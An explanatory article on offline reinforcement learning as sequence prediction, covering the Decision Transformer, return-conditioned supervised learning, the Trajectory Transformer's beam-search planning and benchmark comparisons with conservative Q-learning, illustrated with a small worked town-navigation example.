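# Language models as offline reinforcement learners: sequence prediction, the Decision Transformer and planning

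## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what has next-token prediction to do with it?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with choosing actions. A program, called the agent, acts step by step, receives numerical rewards, and changes how it chooses actions to collect more reward. Ordinarily, it learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try actions as it learns, and must work out a good way of acting solely from a fixed record of what others did and what rewards followed.

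Language models come from a different tradition, in which developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that people have written. The two fields connect because a record of behaviour is also a sequence. A model that predicts the next item in a series of situations, actions and rewards will sometimes have to predict an action, which a machine can then carry out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) made the idea prominent with *Decision Transformer*, in which they trained a GPT-style network on such records.

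### A small decision problem

Take a town with five places, A, B, C, D and G, and six one-way streets: A to B, A to C, C to B, B to D, B to G, and D to G. A walker wants to reach G and pays 1 for every street. (Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a shortest-path problem of the same kind.)

The walker's current location is the state, the choice of street is the action, and each street gives a reward of −1. A trajectory is one complete recorded walk, with its states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of the rewards, so A–B–G has a return of −2, while A–B–D–G and A–C–B–G both have a return of −3. The return-to-go is the same sum counted from a given point onwards, so a walker at B who goes on to D and then G has a return-to-go of −2. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

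Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ gives the probability of each next state after a given action. The π factors, which describe the agent's choices, alternate with the $T$ factors, which describe how the world responds. Learning can change only the π factors. In the town $T$ is trivial, since taking the street to B always leads to B, but in a hospital or a card game the same action can lead to different states.

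### Learning from a fixed record

Suppose the record holds just two walks, A–B–D–G and C–B–G. The behaviour policy is the rule (or mixture of rules) that produced them. At B, it led to D once and to G once.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. In the town, the clone goes from A to B and then picks D or G with equal probability, for an average return of −2.5. Levine and colleagues cite a result that, even when every recorded action is optimal, the upper bound on the clone's mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, because one mistake can lead to states the record doesn't cover, where more mistakes become likely.

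A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, and a Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Under the behaviour policy, the Q-value at B is −1 for the street to G and −2 for the street to D. Both functions depend on the policy. For example, if the walker always took the street to G from B, the value of B would be −1 instead of −1.5.

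Dynamic programming computes values backwards, from later states to earlier ones. D is worth −1, B is worth −1 because the better street leads straight to G, and so A is worth −2. The general rule for the best achievable Q-values is

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards (1 in the town). Q-learning applies this rule to recorded steps, moving its estimate on the left towards the quantity on the right. The walk it arrives at, A–B–G, appears nowhere in the record. The method has joined the start of one walk to the end of the other, which researchers call stitching.

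The problem is the "max", which ranges over every available action, including those that nobody took. The street from A to C is open, but neither walk used it. A neural network will still produce some number for it, perhaps −1, when the true value is −3. The maximum then selects this overestimate, and in a larger town the error would spread to every place from which one can reach A. An agent that could walk the streets would try C, find the return lower than estimated and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try C.

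Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much this matters in practice. They let one agent control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for a million time steps, and trained a second agent with the same algorithm on the same data as it came in. The second agent differed only in that it never acted, yet it did much worse in every trial. In another run, they trained an agent on a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. More data is not an obvious remedy. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which performance rises and then collapses as training continues, even with larger datasets, so the problem isn't ordinary overfitting.

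Every offline reinforcement learning algorithm faces the same difficulty. To do better than the behaviour in the data, a learner has to act differently, so it has to estimate what would have happened under different actions. How well it can do this depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the states, actions or returns that a good policy needs. If no recorded walk came near G, it may be impossible to find the way there.

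### Text as a record of actions

A language model assigns a probability to a text by the chain rule, which holds for any sequence whatever:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training fits these conditional probabilities by maximum likelihood. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize the sum of $\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ over the training text, which makes that text as probable as possible under the model. The symbols don't have to be words, so we could run the same procedure on the town's walks, written as strings of places, streets and rewards.

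In reinforcement learning terms, the context so far is the state, the next token is the action, each logged document is a trajectory, and the people who wrote the documents are the behaviour policy. On this reading, next-token training is behaviour cloning, since both maximise the log-probability of the recorded action given the state.

The chain rule for text does not match the formula for trajectories exactly. The factors in the trajectory formula alternate between agent and world, whereas a language model learns a single distribution for all of them. This does no harm for an essay by one author, because the "world" only adds each token to the page. But in a transcript of a support chat, half of the tokens are the customer's, and from the adviser's side they belong to $T$, because the adviser can influence them but cannot choose them. The same is true of the line in a laboratory notebook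 that records an experiment's result. A plain next-token objective treats choices and observations alike. The context is also not a full description of the state, since much of what matters in a conversation stays in the speakers' heads.

The larger gap is reward, which most text lacks. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, Levine observes that a conventional language model gives a correct answer to a mathematics problem more probability than a wrong one only because people typed the wrong one less often. The training objective does not measure success. Levine's proposal builds on text that can be paired with an outcome, such as records of tech support (whether the customer's problem went away) or tutoring (whether the pupil passed the exam). Once someone adds these outcomes as rewards, the records become an ordinary dataset for offline reinforcement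 learning.

### Reward as an input

Researchers long generally doubted that plain prediction could make use of rewards in the data without Q-values and the maximum that causes so much trouble. Supervised learning trains a model on examples with known correct answers, so it needs to know the right action, while a reward only measures how well the chosen action went. Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 about converting reinforcement learning entirely into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this."

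*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by changing the goal afterwards. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot fails to score, but it shows how to hit a net placed further to the right. The method therefore stores each episode a second time, replacing the original goal with one that the agent did reach. The paper tests this on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit of a string and the reward stays at −1 until the string matches a target. A standard Q-learning network solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. The idea of learning in hindsight goes back to Kaelbling (1993), and *GCHR* (2025) builds on the same relabelling, with any state reached later in a trajectory as a possible goal. All of these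 methods still use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates values, to learn from the relabelled episodes.

Two groups dropped the values in 2019. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed supplying rewards as inputs instead of predicting them, through commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". Past behaviour then provides the correct answers, because whatever the agent did between two moments is a valid example of how to get the reward it got between them. A single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples.

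Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. At its simplest it is a matter of counting. Among all recorded stretches that start in a given state and earn a given return over a given time, what share began with action *a*? For the town, counting each walk through to its end and leaving out the time limit, the two walks give this table:

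| Place | Return-to-go | Recorded next move |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | to B |
| B | −2 | to D |
| B | −1 | to G |
| C | −2 | to B |
| D | −1 | to G |

At B, requesting a return of −1 now selects the street to G, whereas a clone would choose between the streets with equal probability. At A, the best possible request is −2, but the table has no row for it. Srivastava and colleagues replace the table with a neural network, which can fill such gaps by generalising from similar cases, just as someone who has hit a ball a few times can guess that hitting it harder will send it faster.

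Independently, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method and put its principle neatly: a mediocre trajectory is optimal supervision for the task of getting a mediocre return. Their derivation also locates the improvement. The supervised step only learns which actions went with which return and leaves that relation as it was in the data. Any gain comes from the other step, which shifts the requests towards higher returns. They were frank that a significant gap remained between their results and those of the best reinforcement learning algorithms. (A similar name now covers something else. The method that Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe conditions the agent on alternative reward functions and not on the return it achieved.)

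In their basic form, both of the 2019 algorithms kept collecting data. Srivastava and colleagues, for instance, had the agent aim for a return between the average of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that average, then add the new episode to the record under the return it earned. Setting the target too high therefore did little harm, because the next round of training included the result. A fixed record doesn't allow this correction, so the missing row at A becomes a problem.

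Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave the family its usual name and trace its extension to fixed data to the Decision Transformer and related work. Return-conditioned supervised learning, in their definition, minimises

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau)\big)$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory, and then acts by setting $g$ to a high number. Delete $g(\tau)$ and behaviour cloning is left, which is also the language model's objective.

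### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims should be kept separate: that offline reinforcement learning can be done by next-token prediction, that language models are already offline reinforcement learners, and that language models plan. Support for one does not carry over to the others, even though each readily suggests the next.

The most modest claim is that a sequence model trained on reward-labelled trajectories is an offline learner, which is hardly controversial as a description of the set-up. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that the resulting policy is good only if the data contain the requested return often enough, the world is close to deterministic, and whoever requests the return knows a suitable number to ask for.

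It is a much stronger claim that a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, is an offline learner too. Something in the text would have to serve as the return, and the model would have to have learned how it relates to what people wrote. One candidate is the kind of cue used in a trick Levine mentions, opening a prompt with "I am an expert Python coder" to get better code, which looks much like asking for a high return. But such a cue would have to track success at the task, not just the tone of people who call themselves experts. The evidence would also have to come from base models, because post-training, the later training on chosen examples, preferences or rewards, can introduce such a signal even if ordinary text lacks one.

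The claim that such a model can plan needs a separate argument. Planning means choosing an action by its effect on later states and choices, whether through explicit search or inside the network. The table above picks the right street at B without representing anything that lies beyond it. If we put a prize of 5 on the street from D to G and told the walker about it, a planner at B would turn towards D, but the table would still send anyone who asks for −1 straight to G. So a system can learn from rewards offline without planning. The reverse is also possible, since a search program could use a pure imitator of human text to predict replies and choose its own words accordingly. Showing that a language model plans would require evidence that it takes an action's consequences into account when choosing it, and a good score on familiar tasks does not provide that evidence.

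## How does a Decision Transformer choose actions?

A Decision Transformer chooses actions by return-conditioned supervised learning. It uses a transformer instead of the counting table, and takes several recent steps as input rather than only the current state.

### From a recorded walk to a training example

Chen and colleagues rewrite each trajectory as a sequence of triples $(\hat R_t, s_t, a_t)$, which give the return-to-go, state and action at each step $t$. The walk A–B–D–G becomes (−3, A, to B), (−2, B, to D), (−1, D, to G).

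The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards. If it ran state, action, reward, the only rewards available to a model predicting an action would be those of earlier steps, which measure how well things have gone so far. The user wants to specify how well they should go from here, so the return-to-go, which sums the future rewards, comes before the action. It is easy to compute in training because the record includes all the rewards the walker went on to earn. The individual rewards can still be recovered, since each is the difference between one return-to-go and the next.

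The network receives the last K steps as 3K tokens, because each step has a return, a state and an action. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for most of their simulated robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari video games. A separate learned layer for each kind of token converts it into a vector of 128 numbers. An ordinary transformer adds a vector to each token to mark its position, but here the three tokens of a step share one vector, which marks the time step within the episode. Returns can run into the thousands, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends dividing them by a constant. If the constant is too small, the return dominates the other inputs, and if it is too large, the model may ignore the return.

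The rest is a small GPT, with three layers for the robots and six for Atari. Each layer applies self-attention, which updates every token with a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point. A causal mask blocks whatever comes later, so the only trace of the future is the one that the return-to-go deliberately supplies. At the position of each state $s_t$, the network outputs a prediction of the action $a_t$. Numbering the steps within the window from 1 to K, we can write the training loss as

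$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\ell\big(a_t,\; f_\theta(\hat R_{1:t},\, s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1})\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, $\ell$ is the squared error. For discrete ones, such as joystick moves, it is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the recorded action.

The Decision Transformer's loss covers only actions, which are one in every three tokens, whereas a language model is trained to predict every token. Chen and colleagues found that predicting states and returns as well did not improve performance. Training therefore does not require the network to predict the state that follows an action.

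### The acting loop

To act, the user picks a target return and runs this loop:

```
target  = the return to ask for
history = empty
state   = first observation

until the episode ends:
    append target and state to history
    drop everything older than the last K steps
    action = network(history)
    carry out action; observe reward and next state
    append action to history
    target = target - reward
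    state  = next state
```

Subtracting each reward from the target keeps the input in the same form as the training data, where each return-to-go equals the previous one minus the reward just received. If a walker at A starts with a target of −3 and receives a reward of −1 for the first street, the new target is −3 − (−1) = −2.

So the loop aims for the target return rather than the highest possible return, and a low target reliably produces poor play. An agent that collects most of its target early will then act like agents in the training data that had little return left to collect. When Chen and colleagues varied the target, the achieved returns correlated strongly with the requested ones on every task, and matched them almost perfectly on Pong and two of the robot tasks.

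Someone therefore has to choose the target return. For the robots, Chen and colleagues mostly used an expert's return, but for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, half of that worked better because the recorded returns were relatively low. For the Atari games, they used either the highest return in the data or five times that. With the larger target, subtracting the rewards received makes little difference, since an agent that matched the best recorded game would still finish with a target four times that game's total. On Seaquest, a submarine game, high targets sometimes yielded more than the best recorded episode. In general, though, targets above the best recorded return take the network outside its training data, where its output depends on how it extrapolates.

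### The shortest-path example

Chen and colleagues introduce their method with an example that doesn't quite use this loop. They generated a random graph of 20 nodes and 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with a reward of −1 for each step until the walk reached the goal. Although none of the walks was an expert demonstration, a GPT model trained on them produced paths close to the shortest possible.

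The town is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that three random walks gave these returns-to-go:

| Walk | at A | at C | at B | at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–B–D–G | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| A–B–D–G | −3 | | −2 | −1 |
| C–B–G | | −2 | −1 | |

Suppose we start at A and, at each place, ask for the highest return recorded from there. At A this is −3, and the walk that earned it went to B. At B it is −1, and the walk that earned it went straight to G. The resulting path, A–B–G, has a return of −2, which is higher than the return of either recorded walk from A.

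With a target of −3, the acting loop again moves first to B, where the target becomes −2. Both recorded walks with −2 at B turned towards D, so the loop follows A–B–D–G and earns the requested return of −3. To get the shorter path, the user would have to ask for −2 at A, a return that no recorded walk earned from there.

What separates the two procedures is a preference for high returns at every node. In the example, the model predicts the return-to-go tokens as well as the actions, and Chen and colleagues multiply its probabilities by a prior that favours short paths:

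$$P(\hat R_t \mid \text{past}) \propto P_{\text{GPT}}(\hat R_t \mid \text{past})\,(T+1-k)^{10}$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps that the return implies and $T$ is the maximum length of a walk, which is 4 in the town. One of the three walks through B had a return-to-go of −1 there, so a model that uses only the current place gives −1 a probability of one third. The prior gives −1 a weight of $4^{10}$ and −2 a weight of $3^{10}$, which raises the probability of −1 to about 90%.

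Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that they left this prior out of their other experiments for simplicity. The example is therefore better evidence for combining sequence prediction with a preference for high returns than for the acting loop that produced their benchmark results.

The hand calculation also ignores how the walker reached B. The GPT model has the earlier returns in its input, and in every recorded walk the return-to-go rises by exactly 1 per street. A network that had learned this rule perfectly would assign zero probability to a return-to-go of −1 at B after −3 at A, and no prior could change that. In the actual experiment, 15.8% of the generated paths appeared in no recorded walk, and the rest matched part of a recorded walk.

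Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, brought the preference back for a single network that plays 41 Atari games. They placed the return after the observation in the sequence, so that the network can predict which returns are plausible given the current screen. At each step they sample a return $R$ with probability proportional to

$$P_\theta(R \mid \text{past})\;\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

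and then an action given that return. With their setting of κ = 10, the exponential favours the top of the range over the bottom by a factor of about 22,000, but a return that the network considers practically impossible still stays improbable. Nobody has to set a target by hand, and training remains ordinary next-token prediction. Lee and colleagues found that the method outscored plain behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games.

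*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) samples high returns in a similar way and can also drop unhelpful history. At each step, it estimates the highest achievable return for several history lengths and uses the length with the highest estimate. In the town, a walker who has come from A to B would do better to drop the first step from the history, because the best return from B is −2 among recorded walks that came from A, but −1 among all recorded walks through B.

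### How much of the past does it need?

Discarding history can help, but a Decision Transformer can also play much worse without it. When Chen and colleagues cut the context to one step (K=1), the score on Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer 100. Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5 and Seaquest from 2.5 to 0.6, while Qbert barely changed. It isn't obvious why history matters here. In principle, the current state is enough to choose the best action if it contains everything relevant, and each state in these Atari experiments already included several recent frames, which show which way the ball is moving.

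They hypothesize that the context helps the model identify which policy produced the actions. The Atari data come from an agent at many stages of its training, so the same screen appears with both clumsy and skilful moves. A few preceding steps would indicate how skilled the player was, making the next action easier to predict. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the model performs worse without the context.

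On simulated robots, a long context seems to add little. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) varied K from 10 to 50 on three of them, and Hopper's score stayed between 109.5 and 110.7. The comparison leaves out K=1, so it doesn't contradict the Atari result. *Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience* (2023) reports that the benefit levels off at about three to five steps, possibly because the current state in these tasks already contains the relevant information.

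Attention may not be essential either. *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (2022) proposed that treating the problem as sequence prediction matters more than using a transformer, and set out to test this by using an LSTM instead, an older network that processes a sequence one item at a time. In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) replaced attention with filters that combine only neighbouring tokens. They report better results than the original Decision Transformer, with less computation.

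Past returns seem even less necessary than past states. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that a list of returns-to-go contains only the latest one, which describes the future, and the differences between them, which are past rewards. Under the standard assumptions, past rewards add no information about the current state beyond what the observations and actions already provide. The network therefore needs only the latest return-to-go and the observations and actions of the last K steps to predict the next action. Their Decoupled Decision Transformer runs only observations and actions through the transformer, then uses the latest return-to-go to rescale and shift the final output just before it is converted into an action. Over nine robot datasets, this raised the average score from about 75.0 to 82.6, with by far the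 largest gain on one Hopper dataset (68.3 to 99.4).

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the original design but masked every return except the latest, and its average rose by only about 0.4 points. The old returns were therefore redundant on these tasks but did little harm, and most of the improvement must come from the new way of feeding in the return.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, limits the finding further. It tests tasks with a simulated robot hand, such as hammering a nail, where a tiny change in the state can make the reward jump. The rescaling method failed on these tasks, and the best results came from letting the network use the returns of the whole window. The paper's explanation is that a sudden change in reward marks an event that the observations don't clearly show. The follow-up still removes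 the returns as separate tokens, which shortens the sequence by a third. Because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, this reduces it to four ninths in theory.

### Searching instead of asking

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained a network similar to the Decision Transformer, at about the same time, but used it differently. Their Trajectory Transformer predicts the entire sequence of states, actions and rewards. They sort every number into one of 100 bins and treat the bins as a vocabulary, so a state of N numbers and an action of M numbers take N + M tokens, plus one each for the reward and the reward-to-go. They train the network to predict each token from the ones before it, as for text, so it also learns how the world responds to actions.

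It can do this accurately over long stretches. For a simulated humanoid, the predicted movements still looked the same as real ones after 100 steps, whereas a standard model that predicts one step at a time could not be made to stay accurate for more than a few dozen. A version that could look back only one step did about as well, so memory was not the main reason. A longer context mattered more when each number in the state was hidden with a probability of 50%.

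To choose actions, Janner and colleagues borrowed beam search from language generation. Normally beam search extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable. They keep the most rewarding instead:

1. Starting from the current state, extend each candidate future by one step (action, reward, reward-to-go and next state), using the model's predictions.
2. Score each candidate by its predicted rewards so far plus the predicted reward-to-go.
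3. Keep the best candidates (256 by default) and repeat, up to 15 steps ahead.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best candidate, observe the real result and start again.

Suppose the search looks two streets ahead from A and the model again uses only the current place. A–B–G scores −2. A–B–D has a reward of −2 so far and −1 still to come, so it scores −3. A–C–B also has a reward of −2 so far, and the three recorded walks had an average return-to-go of about −1.7 at B, so it scores about −3.7. The search picks A–B–G without anyone having to set a target. The −1.7 is an estimate for the walkers in the data, who did not always take the best street from B, but the search uses it only for the part of the route beyond the first two streets.

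A search for high predicted reward could select overestimated actions, as the "max" in Q-learning does. Janner and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling candidate actions from the model's predictions, restricted to the most likely fifth of the bins. For observations, they use only the most likely prediction at each point, which prevents the search from selecting lucky outcomes but also ignores unlikely setbacks.

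*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the Decision Transformer a conditional policy and the Trajectory Transformer something closer to a learned simulator plus a planner. The Decision Transformer goes directly from a requested return to an action, while the Trajectory Transformer plans by generating possible futures and comparing them. The network does not plan on its own; the planning comes from the search. When Janner and colleagues ran ordinary beam search on the same kind of model, keeping the most probable futures, it imitated the agents in the data.

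Searching is also slow. With a long context, choosing one action could take several seconds, which is too long for controlling most physical systems in real time. The search also needs a way to tell which actions are promising. In mazes with a reward only at the exit, the reward-to-go estimates were too uninformative to guide it, so Janner and colleagues replaced them with a Q-function trained by dynamic programming. Janner (2022), in *Sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems*, suggests that such combinations may be the most effective form of the approach.

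## How does it compare with methods that learn values?

The Decision Transformer never estimates what an action is worth, so the obvious test is to run it against methods that do. Chen and colleagues chose conservative Q-learning (CQL) as their main rival, since it was generally the strongest of these methods at the time. CQL deals with overestimated actions by adding a penalty to the ordinary Q-learning error. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, write the penalty as

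$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

where both averages run over the recorded data and α sets the strength. The first term is a soft version of the maximum over all actions, so training lowers whichever Q-values are highest. The second term raises the Q-values of recorded actions. If no recorded walk in the town takes the street from A to C, the penalty pushes that street's value down and nothing pushes it back up.

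### The 2021 results

For Atari, Chen and colleagues used the training history of a DQN, an agent that learns by Q-learning while it plays. They kept 1% of that history, or 500,000 of the 50 million steps for each game. The CQL scores come from the CQL paper. Scores are again scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all the data | Cloning the best 10% |
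|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer lost heavily on Qbert, where it did no better than plain behavior cloning. On Seaquest, every method barely improved on random play. The Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is less certain than it looks, because the standard deviation of its score over three training runs was 97.5.

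The robot tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) has a "medium" dataset from a half-trained agent, a "medium-replay" dataset of what such an agent experienced during training, and a "medium-expert" dataset that adds an expert's runs to the medium ones. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine datasets and CQL averaged 63.9. Chen and colleagues also tested Reacher, a task outside D4RL, and including it lowers the averages to 69.2 and 54.2. Some later texts mix the two pairs of averages. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares 74.7 with 54.2, which nearly doubles the Decision Transformer's lead on the nine datasets.

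Even the correct pair of scores understates CQL's performance. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) noticed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that CQL's scores came from an older version of the datasets, on which results are generally lower. On the version that the Decision Transformer used, CQL averages 77.6, which puts the Decision Transformer slightly behind. Their method, implicit Q-learning, averages 76.9. It estimates the value of the better recorded actions in each state and passes those values back to earlier states, so it never needs a Q-value for an action outside the dataset. It trained in 20 minutes, compared with 16 hours for the Decision Transformer, though faster software accounts for part of the difference.

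The Decision Transformer's clearest win over Q-learning came on a task called Key-to-Door. The agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key at the start. After training on 10,000 random walks, about 3% of which succeeded, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Q-learning has to pass the value of the key back through the empty room one step at a time. The Decision Transformer had the whole episode as its input, with the final outcome already attached to the step where the agent picks up the key.

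Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they withheld all of Hopper's rewards until the last step. On the medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3.

### Cloning only the best trajectories

A much simpler way to use returns is to discard the low-return trajectories and clone the rest. Comparing the Decision Transformer with this method is arguably more important than comparing it with CQL. If the simpler method does equally well, the return-to-go may do little more than select which trajectories the network copies.

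On Key-to-Door, a clone trained only on the successful walks did about as well as the Decision Transformer, reaching 95.1% against 94.6%. Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods on the robot tasks, using the medium and medium-replay datasets and including Reacher. A clone of the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. They report an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, but its eight scores average 54.9. Without Reacher, the two methods are almost equal, at 61.6 for the clone and 61.7 for the Decision Transformer. Kostrikov and colleagues, who include the medium-expert data, report 74.0 for the clone and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer.

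Atari is the exception. Cloning the best 10% of the data worked less well there than cloning all of it, and far less well than the Decision Transformer on Breakout and Pong. The dataset has 500,000 steps, so the best 10% leaves only 50,000 for learning a game from screen images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Decision Transformer generalises better because it also learns from the poorly played games.

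Scarce data may not be the whole explanation, though. Lee and colleagues had about 100 million steps for each of their 41 games, and their model trained on all of them still beat a clone trained on only the top 10% of the data. They had expected this, reasoning that bad play is more varied than good play and shows the consequences of poor decisions. Their agent sampled its own target returns, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the original Decision Transformer's acting loop.

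Chen and colleagues call this kind of cloning unrealistic because finding the best percentage requires testing several in the environment. This objection seems weak, because the Decision Transformer's target return needs the same kind of tuning, and cloning did well in later comparisons that fixed the percentage at 10%.

### Smaller networks and worse data

If most of the Decision Transformer's performance comes from sorting the data, a transformer may be unnecessary. In *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) replaced it with an ordinary network with two hidden layers, which receives the current state and either a target return or a goal. On twelve robot datasets, their return-conditioned network averaged 54.7, the Decision Transformer 57.0, behaviour cloning on the best 10% of the data 56.2 and CQL 63.0. The small network's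 size and regularisation needed careful tuning, and the error on held-out data did not reliably show which settings were best.

Changing what the network conditions on made a larger difference. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and few or none of the recorded runs show a good route from start to finish. The small network averaged 25.6 when given a target return and 53.5 when given the location of the exit. The Decision Transformer averaged 19.8, and CQL's published average is 50.6. The comparison with CQL isn't quite even, because CQL had to learn the exit's location from rewards.

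Emmons and colleagues also tested the small network with different target returns. The medium-expert data for Walker come from two agents, one mediocre and one expert. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, a target of 110 produced about 105, and no target produced anything in between. In effect, the network copied one agent or the other. The Decision Transformer's returns had followed its targets much more smoothly on Walker's medium-replay data, but those data come from an agent that was improving throughout, so they contain many levels of skill to copy.

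The Decision Transformer needs some good trajectories to learn from, and random data may contain almost none. When Emmons and colleagues trained it on data from robots that had moved at random, it averaged 3.9, compared with 100.8 on medium-expert data. Random behaviour scores 0 on this scale, so it had learned almost nothing. CQL scored only 10.1, so these datasets are hard for both methods. Random walks were enough in Key-to-Door because a few of them reach the door with the key. Random joint movements almost never make a robot run, so the model has almost no successful examples to draw on when asked for a high return.

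### One network for many games

Lee and colleagues tested whether scale, which accounts for much of the success of large language models, would also help in offline reinforcement learning. Their Multi-Game Decision Transformer, with 200 million parameters, reached 126% of human performance on 41 Atari games, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for its training data. Its scores rose steadily with network size, while CQL's did not.

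It still scored lower than BCQ, the offline Q-learning method that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed in 2018, when BCQ was trained on each game separately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they were not aiming for the mastery of game-specific agents.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues then showed that the trouble with scaling Q-learning lay largely in how people had built the networks. They changed three things:

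- They used a larger type of image network, the ResNet.
- They had it predict a distribution over returns instead of a single number.
- They normalised its internal features.

With these changes, CQL also improved as the network grew. On data that included near-human play, it scored 114.1% of human level, against 111.8% for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer's score in this comparison, which covers 40 games, is lower than the one Lee and colleagues report. On the first fifth of each game's history, where play averaged 51%, CQL reached 77.8% and the Decision Transformer only 30.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gap on the better data means little, but the gap on the poorer data is large enough that it is hard to attribute to chance.

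People have sometimes overstated these results. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay on how to think about language models, cited the Decision Transformer as matching the best offline reinforcement learning methods despite learning from random trajectories. One of the RvS researchers replied that the original paper uses random data only in toy examples, and pointed to the 4% result for the robots. The essay had also cited the Multi-Game Decision Transformer as evidence that GPT-like models match the best results in games, and the researcher noted that single-game Q-learning had beaten it. The essay's author accepted the correction.

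### Which method suits which data?

In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues systematically varied the data. With rewards at every step, CQL averaged 83.6 on the nine D4RL datasets and the Decision Transformer averaged 77.5. When the states and actions stayed the same but all reward came at the end, CQL fell to 40.8 and the Decision Transformer fell only slightly, to 76.6.

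The source of the data also matters, not just the rewards. On robot-arm tasks with data from partly trained agents, the Decision Transformer succeeded about 90% of the time and CQL about 35%, even with frequent rewards. When skilled people had controlled the arm, plain cloning did best, succeeding 91.3% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the Decision Transformer and 45.6% for CQL. Bhargava and colleagues think these human datasets, with a few hundred demonstrations each, were good enough to copy but too small for the Decision Transformer.

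CQL learned faster from good data, peaking with roughly the best 5% of the trajectories, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes harmed CQL but never the Decision Transformer. Among agents trained on poor data, CQL held up best when the researchers added heavy random noise to the agents' actions at test time. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that the usual benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so. This favors return conditioning, so the noise result matters for interpreting all of these scores.

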